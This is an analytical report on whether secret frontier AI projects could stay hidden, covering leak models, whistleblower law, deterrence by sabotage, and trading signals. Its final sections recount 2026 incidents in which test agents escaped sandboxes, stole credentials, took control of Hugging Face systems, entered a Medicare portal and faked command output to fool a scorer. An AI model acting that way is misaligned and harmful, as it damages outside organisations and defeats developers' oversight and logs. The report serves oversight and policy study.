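The public learned that the Natanz site existed before learning what it was for. The exile group that named it in August 2002 described it as a plant for making nuclear fuel, and independent analysts identified it as a centrifuge plant that December. The two-year delay is counted from the start of construction. Iran had begun working on centrifuges in 1985, so the programme as a whole stayed hidden from the public for 17 years.

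GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, kept its secret longest. It invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. James Ellis proposed the idea in 1969, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. American academics independently published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977, and the internet later relied on them. GCHQ did not publish its work for another twenty years, until a few weeks after Ellis died.

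An advance in AI algorithms would probably be more like GCHQ's discovery than a bomb factory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret project eventually needs a bigger site to reach the frontier.

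Rivals knew about the Manhattan Project, and confirmed the Soviet programme, about three years before the public did. In Iraq and at Natanz, their lead may have been only weeks or months. The median delay before the public knew for certain was nine years, but the median for all secret programmes is probably longer, because the table can't include programmes that nobody has discovered. It includes GCHQ's work only because GCHQ decided to publish it.

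### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, set out to calculate how long a large group can keep a secret. He wanted to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the Moon landings. Suppose that N people know a secret and that each has a chance p of giving it away in any one year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that it comes out within t years is then roughly

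1 − exp(−N·p·t).

N·p is the expected number of leaks per year. The formula gives the chance of at least one leak, assuming leaks happen independently and at a steady rate. Doubling the number of people raises this chance as much as doubling the time.

To estimate p, Grimes used three secrets that whistleblowers had exposed. One was PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Grimes assumed that 30,000 people had known about it for six years, and that by the end the chance of exposure had reached at least 50%. Setting the formula equal to 50% gives

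p = 0.693 / (30,000 × 6) ≈ 3.9 in a million.

His own formula is slightly different and gives 4.09 in a million.

He did the same for the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, and got 4.2 in a million. The third case, faulty forensic science at the FBI, gave 245 in a million, because only about 500 people had worked in the laboratory. Grimes used the lowest of the three estimates to give the conspirators the best chance of keeping their secret. The next table shows what the lowest and highest estimates imply for a secret that must last two years.

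| People who know | Chance of exposure at 4.09 in a million | Chance of exposure at 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.4% | 22% |
| 5,000 | 4% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 56% | Over 99% |

Grimes uses 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the chance that at least one person leaks in a given year, instead of N·p. This makes almost no difference for small groups, but for 100,000 people it lowers the estimate from 56% to 49%. Oddly, it also caps the chance of exposure in the first year at 63%, however many people know, so N·p is probably better for very large groups.

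Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed an error in the equations for groups whose size changes over time. In the original equations, the chance that a secret had already come out could fall as the conspirators died, which is impossible. The correction doesn't affect the results for groups of constant size, so the estimate of p and the figures above remain valid.

The lowest estimate is almost certainly too low. The 30,000 people in the PRISM calculation were the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. If only 1,000 knew about it, p rises to about 123 in a million, and a 500-person project has a 12% chance of exposure within two years instead of 0.4%. The lowest estimate also implies that such a project would last nearly 500 years on average before someone exposed it, which is hard to believe, compared with about eight years at the FBI estimate.

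But all three estimates could also be too high, because Grimes could only study secrets that came out. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen points out that nobody can give examples of secrets that are still being kept, so nobody can say what fraction of secrets leak. Grimes acknowledges the possible bias but thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for it, which nobody has the data to check. His three cases also differ by a factor of 60, so they are a poor basis for any precise figure.

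The model also makes the doubtful assumption that everyone who knows is equally likely to talk. The three whistleblowers were not running the activities they exposed. As Hagen notes, drawing on the philosopher M Dentith, Snowden was a contractor who found out about the surveillance, Frederic Whitehurst exposed forensic fraud that he hadn't committed, and Peter Buxtun heard about Tuskegee through his job in the health service. The people most likely to reveal an AI project may therefore be nearby colleagues who are shocked to discover it, and their number depends on how the organisation shares information, not on the size of the project.

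Grimes also assumes that one leak is enough, but a warning is timely only if someone with the power to act hears it and believes it. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors over about five years before the scandal broke. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, and people inside the health service raised ethical questions in the mid-1960s, but the study continued until 1972.

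The value of p is also unlikely to stay constant. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper that uses the same model, describes the process as memoryless, meaning that the chance of a leak this year doesn't depend on what happened last year. In an AI project it probably would, because an engineer who says nothing while the system writes routine code might go to a regulator when it starts designing pathogens. Leaks would then be more common when they matter most, but they would also come late.

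The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. If all of them had known for three years that it was building a bomb, even the lowest estimate would give a 71% chance of public exposure. But most of them knew only that their work was secret, so far fewer people could have revealed its purpose.

DeepSeek's V3 had roughly 200 contributors, so 500 people is a generous estimate for a secret project that trains a fairly advanced system. Under the model, such a project would more likely than not stay secret for two years, which may be long enough. Hagen points out that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy, and one exposed in its third year may already have achieved its aim.

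### When most of the workers are AI systems

Far fewer people could know about a secret project if AI systems did most of the research. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post that warns it may not be rigorous, makes this its central argument. The post expects AI companies to automate their own research within a few years, and suggests that a company could then keep the resulting burst of progress secret. It calls this "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

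People usually doubt that a project could stay secret because hundreds of researchers would have to know about it, and somebody would talk. The author replies that this assumes people do the research. If AI systems do the work, a very small team of scientists could direct thousands of them. Strict security would also disrupt the work less. It makes human researchers slow and unhappy, and many of them would leave, but AI workers don't resign or go home to their families. In the leak formula, cutting the number of people who know from 500 to 20 reduces the two-year chance of exposure from 22% to 1%, even at the highest estimate of p.

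Intelligence agencies and trading firms already employ people who are used to secrecy, so the argument applies to them at least as well as to AI companies. The post suggests that an AI company could fund secret research by giving quantitative trading firms limited access to its models, or by competing with them. A trading firm already has income from trading.

Replacing researchers with AI systems would do more to hide a project's capabilities than its existence. Even if AI systems did all the research, the project would still need technicians to replace broken chips, accountants to pay for electricity, and guards at the door, and these people would know it exists. The number of people who know what the system can do might fall to a few dozen, while the number who know about the building stays in the hundreds.

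AI systems working on a secret project may also leak it. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to contact the authorities or the press when testers gave it evidence of serious wrongdoing and the means to act. Developers of a secret project would presumably try to train this behaviour out, but they would have to notice it first.

The post also considers the objection that the large data centres such research needs would give it away. The author answers that a company would build most of them before the rapid progress began, and that a data centre running AI researchers looks the same as one serving a chatbot. The author concedes that outsiders might notice a company with far more computing power than its public products need. They would have to know how much each product uses, which companies rarely publish.

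Raising money is harder for a company with no impressive product to show investors. The author thinks the research might cost anywhere from $70 million to $2 trillion, and takes $10 billion to $100 billion as the main case. Private investors have financed projects of that size before, such as the $54 billion Gorgon gas project in Australia, and a company could keep selling weaker models in the meantime. The full range is too wide to show who could afford such a project, since many trading firms could pay a cost near the bottom but almost no one except the largest states could pay one near the top.

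One commenter doubts that progress would be sudden and says the evidence so far points against secrecy, because companies have competed by releasing their models. The author replies that steady progress inside a company can look sudden from outside. If a company releases a model every six months and its systems improve by one unit a month, the public sees jumps of six units. If research speeds up threefold and the release schedule doesn't change, the jumps grow to eighteen units, while people inside the company still see steady progress.

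The same commenter argues that if only one or two firms could make such breakthroughs, governments would know which firms to watch. This is somewhat reassuring about the leading AI companies, but less so about a project inside a government agency.

Even an employee who spoke out might not be believed. The author expects that if an AI researcher announced online that the intelligence explosion had begun, many people would dismiss it as hype because they have heard similar claims for years. A report that the system had already caused harm might be more convincing. Another commenter says that a whistleblower would need evidence, such as the model's research output, logs of its work or internal correspondence. The author agreed and became slightly more optimistic about credible warnings. An employee who shares documents faces a harder legal problem than one who only talks, especially if the documents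 are classified.

### Who may speak, and to whom

An American intelligence employee who is worried about a secret AI project can lawfully report it to an inspector general and, through that office, to the congressional intelligence committees. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives the inspector general 14 days to decide whether a complaint is credible, and the head of the agency another seven to forward it. In principle, the committees could hear of a dangerous project within three weeks of a complaint.

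The procedure covers an "urgent concern", which includes serious abuses and violations of law but not differences of opinion about public policy. An agency could argue that a lawful but reckless AI project is a matter of policy. An agency can also miss the deadline for forwarding a complaint. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine for about three weeks past the deadline.

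Later laws forbid agencies to punish employees who use this procedure, but employees who are punished anyway must generally seek a remedy within the government, not in court. Nothing protects an employee who gives classified information to a journalist. Each count under the Espionage Act can bring up to ten years in prison. American prosecutors charged Snowden under the act in 2013, and he has lived in Russia since. British intelligence staff have no public-interest defence under the Official Secrets Act 1989.

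An employee of a trading firm has more freedom to talk and might receive a large reward for it. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. According to Scher, it has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous if they act through a lawyer, and firms cannot legally use confidentiality agreements to stop staff from talking to the SEC. The hedge fund D. E. Shaw paid a $10 million penalty in 2023 over agreements that could have had that effect.

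The SEC rewards information about violations of securities law, but training a powerful model in secret doesn't violate that law. If a fund spent investors' money on a general AI system after promising to spend it on something else, an employee who reported it might qualify for a reward. With a penalty of $50 million, the reward would be $5 million to $15 million. If the owners paid for the system themselves and misled nobody, the employee would get no reward, however dangerous the system was. The employee might also be unsure whether reporting it was legal, because the federal protection for disclosing trade secrets to officials covers only reports of suspected violations of law.

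Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected certain employees of frontier AI developers who tell state or federal authorities that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this, but doesn't have to show that anyone has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports. The law protects only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may leave out an engineer who trains the model or a technician who maintains the chips.

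These rules could also protect staff at a trading firm. If a fund counts as a frontier developer under SB 53, its risk staff have the same protection as their counterparts at OpenAI. New York's general labour law already protects employees who tell a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law isn't limited to AI and has no computing threshold, so it would also protect staff who report such a danger from a smaller model.

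Since August 2026, European Union law has protected whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act. A bill that US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI employees across the United States, including when they report dangers that existing law doesn't prohibit.

None of these AI rules allows an employee to disclose classified information. An engineer working on a classified version of a company's AI model has to raise concerns about it through the government's channels, even if a colleague could take the same concern about the commercial version to California's attorney general. The protection is therefore weakest where the public has the fewest other ways of finding out, although members of Congress with access to classified programmes might still hear of the concern.

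Scher lists whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects under a future international agreement. He proposes financial rewards like the SEC's and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Asylum could matter more than money to someone in Pasechnik's position, who can't safely report anything at home. These offers do little to expose projects in countries that are bound by no agreement and don't want to protect informers.

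### Foreign spies

A rival state can recruit an employee, break into the project's computers or intercept its messages, so it doesn't need anyone to volunteer information. It can also look for gaps in published research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

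The same approach has some promise for AI. Scher estimates that the researchers relevant to frontier development number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for a large intelligence service to keep track of many of them. If thirty of the best left their jobs within a few months and stopped publishing, a rival would want to know where they had gone. But AI companies already keep much of their research to themselves, so a halt in publishing is weaker evidence of a secret project than it was in 1942. Automated research would leave even less evidence, because a project that used AI systems in place of researchers would hire fewer people away from other jobs.

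Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. A nuclear programme also needs uranium, and its plants may release telltale particles, which an AI project would not. Spies would have to rely more on people, communications and financial clues such as unusual payments for chip rentals.

A foreign intelligence service that learns of a secret project may not tell the public, because doing so could expose its source. The British and Americans kept most of what Pasechnik told them private for years, even though he had already escaped.

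### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists, including Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks and former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, want to base a security policy on what rivals can find out about each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states can deter one another from racing for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

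Their reasoning starts from a state whose rival is close to superintelligence. The rival might lose control of its system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps become strong enough to dominate everyone else. The first state has reason to stop the project either way, and the rival, knowing this, has less reason to begin.

The threatened state would begin with espionage. It could then secretly tamper with the rival's training runs, escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think each superpower can already do this to the other. They say spying on most AI companies would take only one unknown flaw in Slack or iPhones, and that satellites would easily spot a giant government project in the desert.

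The threat of sabotage can't deter an owner who expects to keep the project hidden. Suppose a state would gain 100 from winning the race and lose 50 if a rival sabotaged its project (invented numbers again), and that sabotage always works once the rival has seen the project. The state gains on average by racing whenever the chance of being seen is below two thirds. The threat also gives it another reason to hide the project, because rivals can't sabotage what they haven't noticed.

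In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold's main criticism of deterrence is that rivals' progress is hard to see. He thinks chips, computing and data centres are poor guides to progress because better algorithms can produce a breakthrough on modest hardware. His example is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek had already published V3, which weakens the example, but a rival that missed a published model could certainly miss a secret one.

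Arnold also doubts that spies could keep up with a sudden advance, or watch a dozen or more laboratories with several sites each. He warns that spying raises tensions, because the target can't tell whether a foreign agent wants to measure its progress or steal its methods.

Both false alarms and missed projects could be disastrous. If the United States saw China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service and mistook it for a race to superintelligence, it might attack a harmless project and start a wider conflict. If it missed a new design that needed fewer chips, it might respond too late or not at all. Each side also knows that the other could make these mistakes, which makes striking first more tempting.

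Other critics share the doubt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* argues that the scheme's red lines, the points at which a state would resort to sabotage, are unclear and impossible to monitor. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will be able to see a rival approaching the critical threshold.

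Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that any race to superintelligence would suffer from poor visibility. States would fear one another's hidden progress even if no one had proposed MAIM, and without agreed steps of escalation they might go straight to war. They add that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' AI projects as part of their job, and that security at most AI laboratories is remarkably lax.

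Hendrycks and Khoja also defend the red lines. The clearest is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. One critic suggested that this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. They say that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. They also think a threat can work without being precise. American generals have hinted that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja think the danger of sabotage would eventually push states to let each other verify what their data centres are doing.

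Their reply about races in general is a fair argument that MAIM is better than having no plan, but it doesn't make a hidden project easier to see. Also, the evidence of lax security comes from commercial laboratories, whose staff use ordinary phones and messaging programs. A classified project on an isolated network would be a much harder target, though Fuchs and Hall showed that isolation doesn't stop a trusted insider.

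The red line, fully automated research, is hard to monitor. It could begin inside an existing data centre with no new building or extra chips. If the argument about AI workers is right, it is also the activity that the fewest people would need to know about. A rival might need a source among the few people directing the work, or access to the computers.

MAIM is also a theory about how states respond to each other, such as how China might respond to an American project. If a trading firm secretly trained a dangerous model, its own government would handle the case, and would normally investigate the firm rather than sabotage the project. A foreign intelligence service that found the project first might prefer to steal the model and not tell the firm's regulator.

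## Would a hidden system give itself away by what it does?

The owners of a secret project can hide its building, staff and chip orders, but presumably they want to use the system for something. A trading firm would probably use it to make money, and the people who lose money to it might notice. An intelligence agency might use it to break into computers, whose owners might also notice. In 2026 several AI companies' systems accidentally broke into other organisations' computers, and those incidents provide some evidence of who notices and how fast.

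### Would traders be the first to know?

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and business at the Wharton School, has claimed that traders would be the first to know about a secret superhuman AI, because their strategies would stop working while some unknown firm kept winning. According to Nikulina's *Financial markets offer fastest profits for superhuman AI, Ethan Mollick notes*, he also thinks that whoever built it would hide it for as long as possible to profit from markets. Gentic.news reported this second argument on 30 March 2026 in *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret*.

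How fast a trader would notice depends on how much luck there is in the results. Suppose a fund earns 10% a year on average, and luck typically moves a year's result up or down by 5%. A hidden competitor then cuts the average to 5%. After T years, luck still blurs the fund's measured average by about 5%/√T. A careful manager might want the drop to be twice that large before ruling out a bad spell:

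5% = 2 × 5%/√T, so T = 4 years.

A high-frequency firm makes thousands of small trades a day, so its luck evens out faster. If luck moved its yearly result by only 1%, the firm would notice the same drop in about two months. So Mollick's claim is fairly plausible for the fastest traders but much less plausible for ordinary funds.

Firms can notice a loss without knowing what caused it. In August 2007, many funds that traded by computer model lost heavily within a few days, in what traders call the Quant Quake, and they noticed almost at once. The finance newsletter Capital Gains explains that the funds held similar positions with borrowed money, so when one of them sold, all of them lost. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo later inferred from price data that somebody had sold off one or more large portfolios in a hurry, but people can still only guess who sold first.

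Returns fall when too many investors chase the same price gaps, according to an article from the business school Chicago Booth. So a trader whose method stopped working would also suspect imitators long before suspecting a secret AI.

A trading firm with a hidden AI system might also take too little from each trader for anyone to notice. XTX, the London firm with the 25,000 GPUs, trades $250 billion a day. If a better model earned it an extra thousandth of a percent of that amount, the firm would gain $2.5 million a day, or about $625 million over 250 trading days. The traders on the other side would lose one cent for every $1,000 they traded.

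### The Omega Team's choice

Mollick assumes that the owners would trade. *Life 3.0*, a 2017 book on the future of AI by the physicist Max Tegmark, opens with a story about people who decide not to. In the story, a group inside a company, the Omega Team, secretly builds Prometheus, an AI that excels at programming other AI systems. The team first uses it to earn money on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Their money doubles every eight hours until they are making about $1 million a day and can't earn more without attracting attention.

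The team considers the stock market next. They expect to beat other investors easily but to earn much less than they could by selling their own products. They also consider having Prometheus hack companies for inside information to trade on, but decide it isn't worth the attention it might draw. So they start a media company, fill it with films that Prometheus makes, and pretend to buy them from small studios in places that few journalists would visit. After three months the company takes in over $100 million a day.

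This is fiction, so it's only as good as the Omegas' reasoning. Their reasoning seems right for a team that starts with nothing but a brilliant system, because a product can reach billions of customers while a trade needs somebody to take the other side. It's less convincing for a trading firm, which already has accounts, exchange connections and a reputation for unexplained profits. New trades would blend in with its old ones, so they would be less noticeable than a sudden film business. Even the Omegas' media company attracts speculation that strong AI is behind it, and they need a disinformation campaign to counter it.

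An AI could also be a mediocre trader but dangerous in other ways. *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (Bell, Haghani and White, 2026) revisits an experiment in which 120 finance-trained adults each received $50 and the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* a day early, with any market moves blacked out. The players could bet on American shares and government bonds, and could borrow money to do so. In the new version, leading AI models also got the next day's news. Like the human players, the models struggled to avoid ruin and make a profit, according to The Economist's *Why ChatGPT, Claude and finance students still struggled to profit on sharemarket*.

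Impressive results on past prices are also a poor guide, because a language model may have read about those price moves in its training data. Texas McCombs' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* cites research in which performance fell by 50% or more on data from outside the period researchers had used to tune the models. These tests used public models, so they are weak evidence of what a trading firm could build for itself. But they suggest that a system good enough to break into a bank's computers might have no visible effect on the bank's share price.

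### The Flash Crash, Jane Street and Medallion

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell almost 1,000 points below its previous close and then recovered most of the loss, all within about half an hour. Traders noticed the Flash Crash within minutes, but the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission took 147 days to publish their main explanation. They traced the start to one investment company's automated sale of about $4.1 billion in futures, which are contracts to trade at a later date.

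Their report didn't mention Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. British police arrested him on 21 April 2015, almost five years after the crash, and the American charges against him became public that day. Prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing large orders to move the price and cancelling them before anyone can accept. He pleaded guilty in 2016, though economists still dispute how much he contributed to the crash.

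The regulators could demand the records of every order, and they still took five years to charge one man who used a fairly simple program. A losing trader can't demand those records, so has little hope of working out that a stranger's profits come from an AI.

Jane Street's options strategy in India, mentioned earlier, became public because of the firm's own lawsuit. The Indian regulator's allegations concern trades from January 2023 onwards. A court hearing revealed that the market was India in April 2024, about 15 months later, and the regulator barred the firm in July 2025. A study by the regulator found that 93% of individual traders in Indian derivatives lost money in the three years to March 2024. Most of them would probably have lost money without Jane Street, so their losses were not evidence against any particular firm.

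A firm with a secret AI would presumably think hard before suing anyone over it.

The Medallion fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, is the best example of well-known success that outsiders couldn't explain. It returned 66% a year on average before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book about the firm. Outsiders knew for decades that the returns were extraordinary and that mathematicians and physicists produced them with statistical models, but they still don't know much about the models. In 2014 Senate investigators published details of the firm's trading arrangements with banks, but they were examining its taxes, not how it predicted prices.

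If Renaissance replaced its models with a general AI system and its returns stayed about the same, nobody outside could tell. If the returns rose, outsiders could explain the rise in many other ways, including better data, a faster connection to the exchange, more borrowing, inside information, and fraud. The financial analyst Harry Markopolos began warning the SEC in 2000 that Bernard Madoff's returns were too good to be true, but Madoff's fraud didn't collapse until December 2008. Luck can also explain some records. Out of 1,000 funds that guess at random, about one will beat the market ten years in a row.

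### How much a market can pay

Medallion also shows that even a very good strategy can profitably invest only a limited amount of money. If the fund had started with $10 billion and reinvested everything at 66% a year, it would have had about $1.6 trillion after ten years and $20 trillion after fifteen. Renaissance instead kept the fund at roughly $10 billion for years and paid out the profits.

The reason is that a large order moves the price against the person placing it. Suppose a model finds shares that are about to rise by 0.10%. Buying them pushes the price up, and this cost grows roughly with the square root of the order's size. If an order of $1 million costs 0.02% (an invented figure), an order of Q million dollars earns

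Q million × (0.10% − 0.02% × √Q).

An order of $1 million earns $800. Profit peaks at $3,700 for an order of about $11 million. An order of $25 million breaks even, and one of $100 million loses $100,000. A smarter system could find more such opportunities and make better forecasts, but it couldn't buy $100 million of these shares without pushing the price up.

A trading firm's hidden AI would be harder to notice because the firm already has a financial reason to split trades into small pieces and spread them over many markets, as someone trying to hide would. Jane Street's trading revenue was about $20.5 billion in 2024, so an extra $1 billion from an AI system would be within the range of a good year. Trading firms also don't have to explain where a profit came from in the reports they file with supervisors.

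Market effects might reveal a hidden system if its owner were greedy or careless enough to take large profits from many markets at once, but even then traders would learn only that someone was making them.

### When AI agents reached other people's computers

Break-ins leave better evidence than trades because a computer's owner can see which files an intruder opened and which commands it ran. In 2026, AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out a task on their own) got into outside organisations' computers while companies were training or testing the agents. The table lists the main cases, with days since the start of each event in brackets.

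| Case | Event | Developer knew | Victim or government knew | Public knew | First to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (9) | Attack: by 16 July (5 at most). Source: 20 July (9) | Attack: 16 July (5). Source: 21 July (10) | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (54 at most) | 11 September (84) | 24 September (97) | OpenAI |
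| Anthropic, earliest of three cases | April | 24 July (85–114) | 27 July (88–117) | 30 July (91–120) | Anthropic, as far as anyone has reported |
| Google and three companies | May | By late July (91 at most) | Unclear | 18 September (110–140) | Unclear, possibly the test provider |

Of the eight organisations in the table, only Hugging Face is known to have noticed on its own. Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, did not notice. Neither did two of the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). There is no clear account of whether the other four noticed.

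### Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has roughly 900 tasks in which an AI has to turn a known software bug into a working attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The agents were supposed to work in sandboxes, sealed environments with no internet access. From 8 July they got out through a flaw in a server that supplied them with software packages, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. They then looked for answers on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

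On 11 July one agent uploaded a specially built dataset file that made Hugging Face's computers disclose passwords and other credentials. Other agents reused the trick. By 13 July they had administrator-level control of part of the company's systems and had copied four private collections of code.

Hugging Face's monitoring software, which uses AI to sort real alarms from false ones, caught the intrusion. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says staff worked out from more than 17,000 logged events that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from start to finish, but did not know which model it used. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still did not name the attacker on 20 July.

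OpenAI found out about the attack almost by accident. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July (16 July according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* by Willison, 2026), but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security team to the agents' activity on its own servers. The next day the team found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. While investigating, it had also found the address of an OpenAI server, which might eventually have led it to OpenAI anyway.

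The public learned the scale of the attack later still. OpenAI let two people from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and one from the safety group Redwood Research work at its offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, 46 days after the intrusion began. It reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Until then, people had thought one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

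Most of the activity came from a prototype that OpenAI had no plans to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had named in public, accounted for only about 5%. Hugging Face therefore learned a good deal about what an unreleased system could do before it knew the system existed, whereas evidence of capability usually comes last. This is the closest thing on record to a hidden system giving itself away.

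Even people with full access to a system can see a warning and not realise how serious it is. OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over the package server. They rebuilt it, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July, the day before agents got out again. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

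The agents also tried to tamper with the evidence. More than 7% of the transcripts that Greenblatt and his colleagues studied contained false output, where an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The examples they saw were easy to spot, and the agents mostly seemed to be trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. But a developer can't be sure that its own logs will always reveal what its system has done.

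### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a Medicare statistics website early on 19 June, Australian time, and read some files that weren't public. Services Australia didn't notice. OpenAI had a record of the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and test runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

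OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI emailed an inbox for tips from the public at 2.42am on 10 September, and staff read the email the next afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public five days later.

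The 84 days that Albanese cites in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from 18 June, the US date, to the email. The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records, and the agency rated the incident as low impact. The agent also deleted nothing and the website kept working, which may be why nobody noticed.

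### How one discovery led to the others

The long delays at Anthropic and Google ended within days of each other, probably because the discoveries all followed from a single one. Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. Anthropic started checking its own tests on 23 July after learning of OpenAI's disclosure, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. It went through more than 141,000 test runs (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*) and had found all three incidents by the next day.

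On 27 July Anthropic told the three organisations and Irregular, an outside company that had provided the tests. Irregular then told all the affected AI companies in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google may have learned of its own case this way, or it may already have known. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in the broader review it began after the Hugging Face attack, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports.

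So the table's four detection times aren't independent. The records of the April, May and June incidents were already on the companies' own computers, or their test provider's, but someone needed a reason to look. Once Anthropic had one, it needed only a day. Without Hugging Face's monitoring, OpenAI might still have found the agents through its 19 July alert, but no outsider would have been waiting for an explanation, and Anthropic might not have checked.

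Hugging Face may also be unusually good at detecting intrusions, because it is an AI company with AI-based monitoring and its own specialists. Its attackers were noisy, too. A hospital or small bank facing a few careful intrusions would probably do worse.

More cases came out in the autumn, so the count by September was higher than it had looked in July. On 16 September, OpenAI published reports on six other incidents of unwanted behaviour. Meta disclosed a case from Irregular's tests, and Anthropic reported a fourth break-in after one of its researchers resigned over safety concerns. According to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Google was one of the last big AI companies without a disclosure of this kind.

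### Why a secret owner would tell less

OpenAI had strong reasons to own up in July. The victim had already gone public, other companies were investigating, and OpenAI sells its models to customers who need to trust it. An agency or a fund in the same position would have less to gain and more to lose. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*), so a fund that came forward might be confessing to a crime. It would also reveal the powerful AI system it wanted to hide. An agency might be legally barred from saying anything.

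Even the companies were slow to disclose incidents unprompted. Google argued that it had no need to announce its case because its safety checks had worked as intended. Its model, Gemini, had guessed one company's password and used login details from public records to enter the other two, and in each case it stopped before going further. The public found out when the *Wall Street Journal* reported it, at least seven weeks after Google knew. OpenAI's rules for publishing incidents, issued on 16 September, put cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track" for security reasons.

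A government that discovers a break-in may not want publicity either. When staff in the responsible Australian minister's office worried that OpenAI might announce the Medicare breach first, the head of information security at Services Australia said he would ask the company not to publish anything unless both sides agreed. The detailed timeline became public, on 23 November, only because a senator had asked for the documents.

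All of these break-ins were also accidents, and the agents made little effort to hide where they came from. An agency that deliberately used an AI system to spy would route its attacks through other people's computers and copy another country's methods. The victim might recognise from the speed of the attack that a machine was behind it, as Hugging Face did, but never find out who was running the machine.

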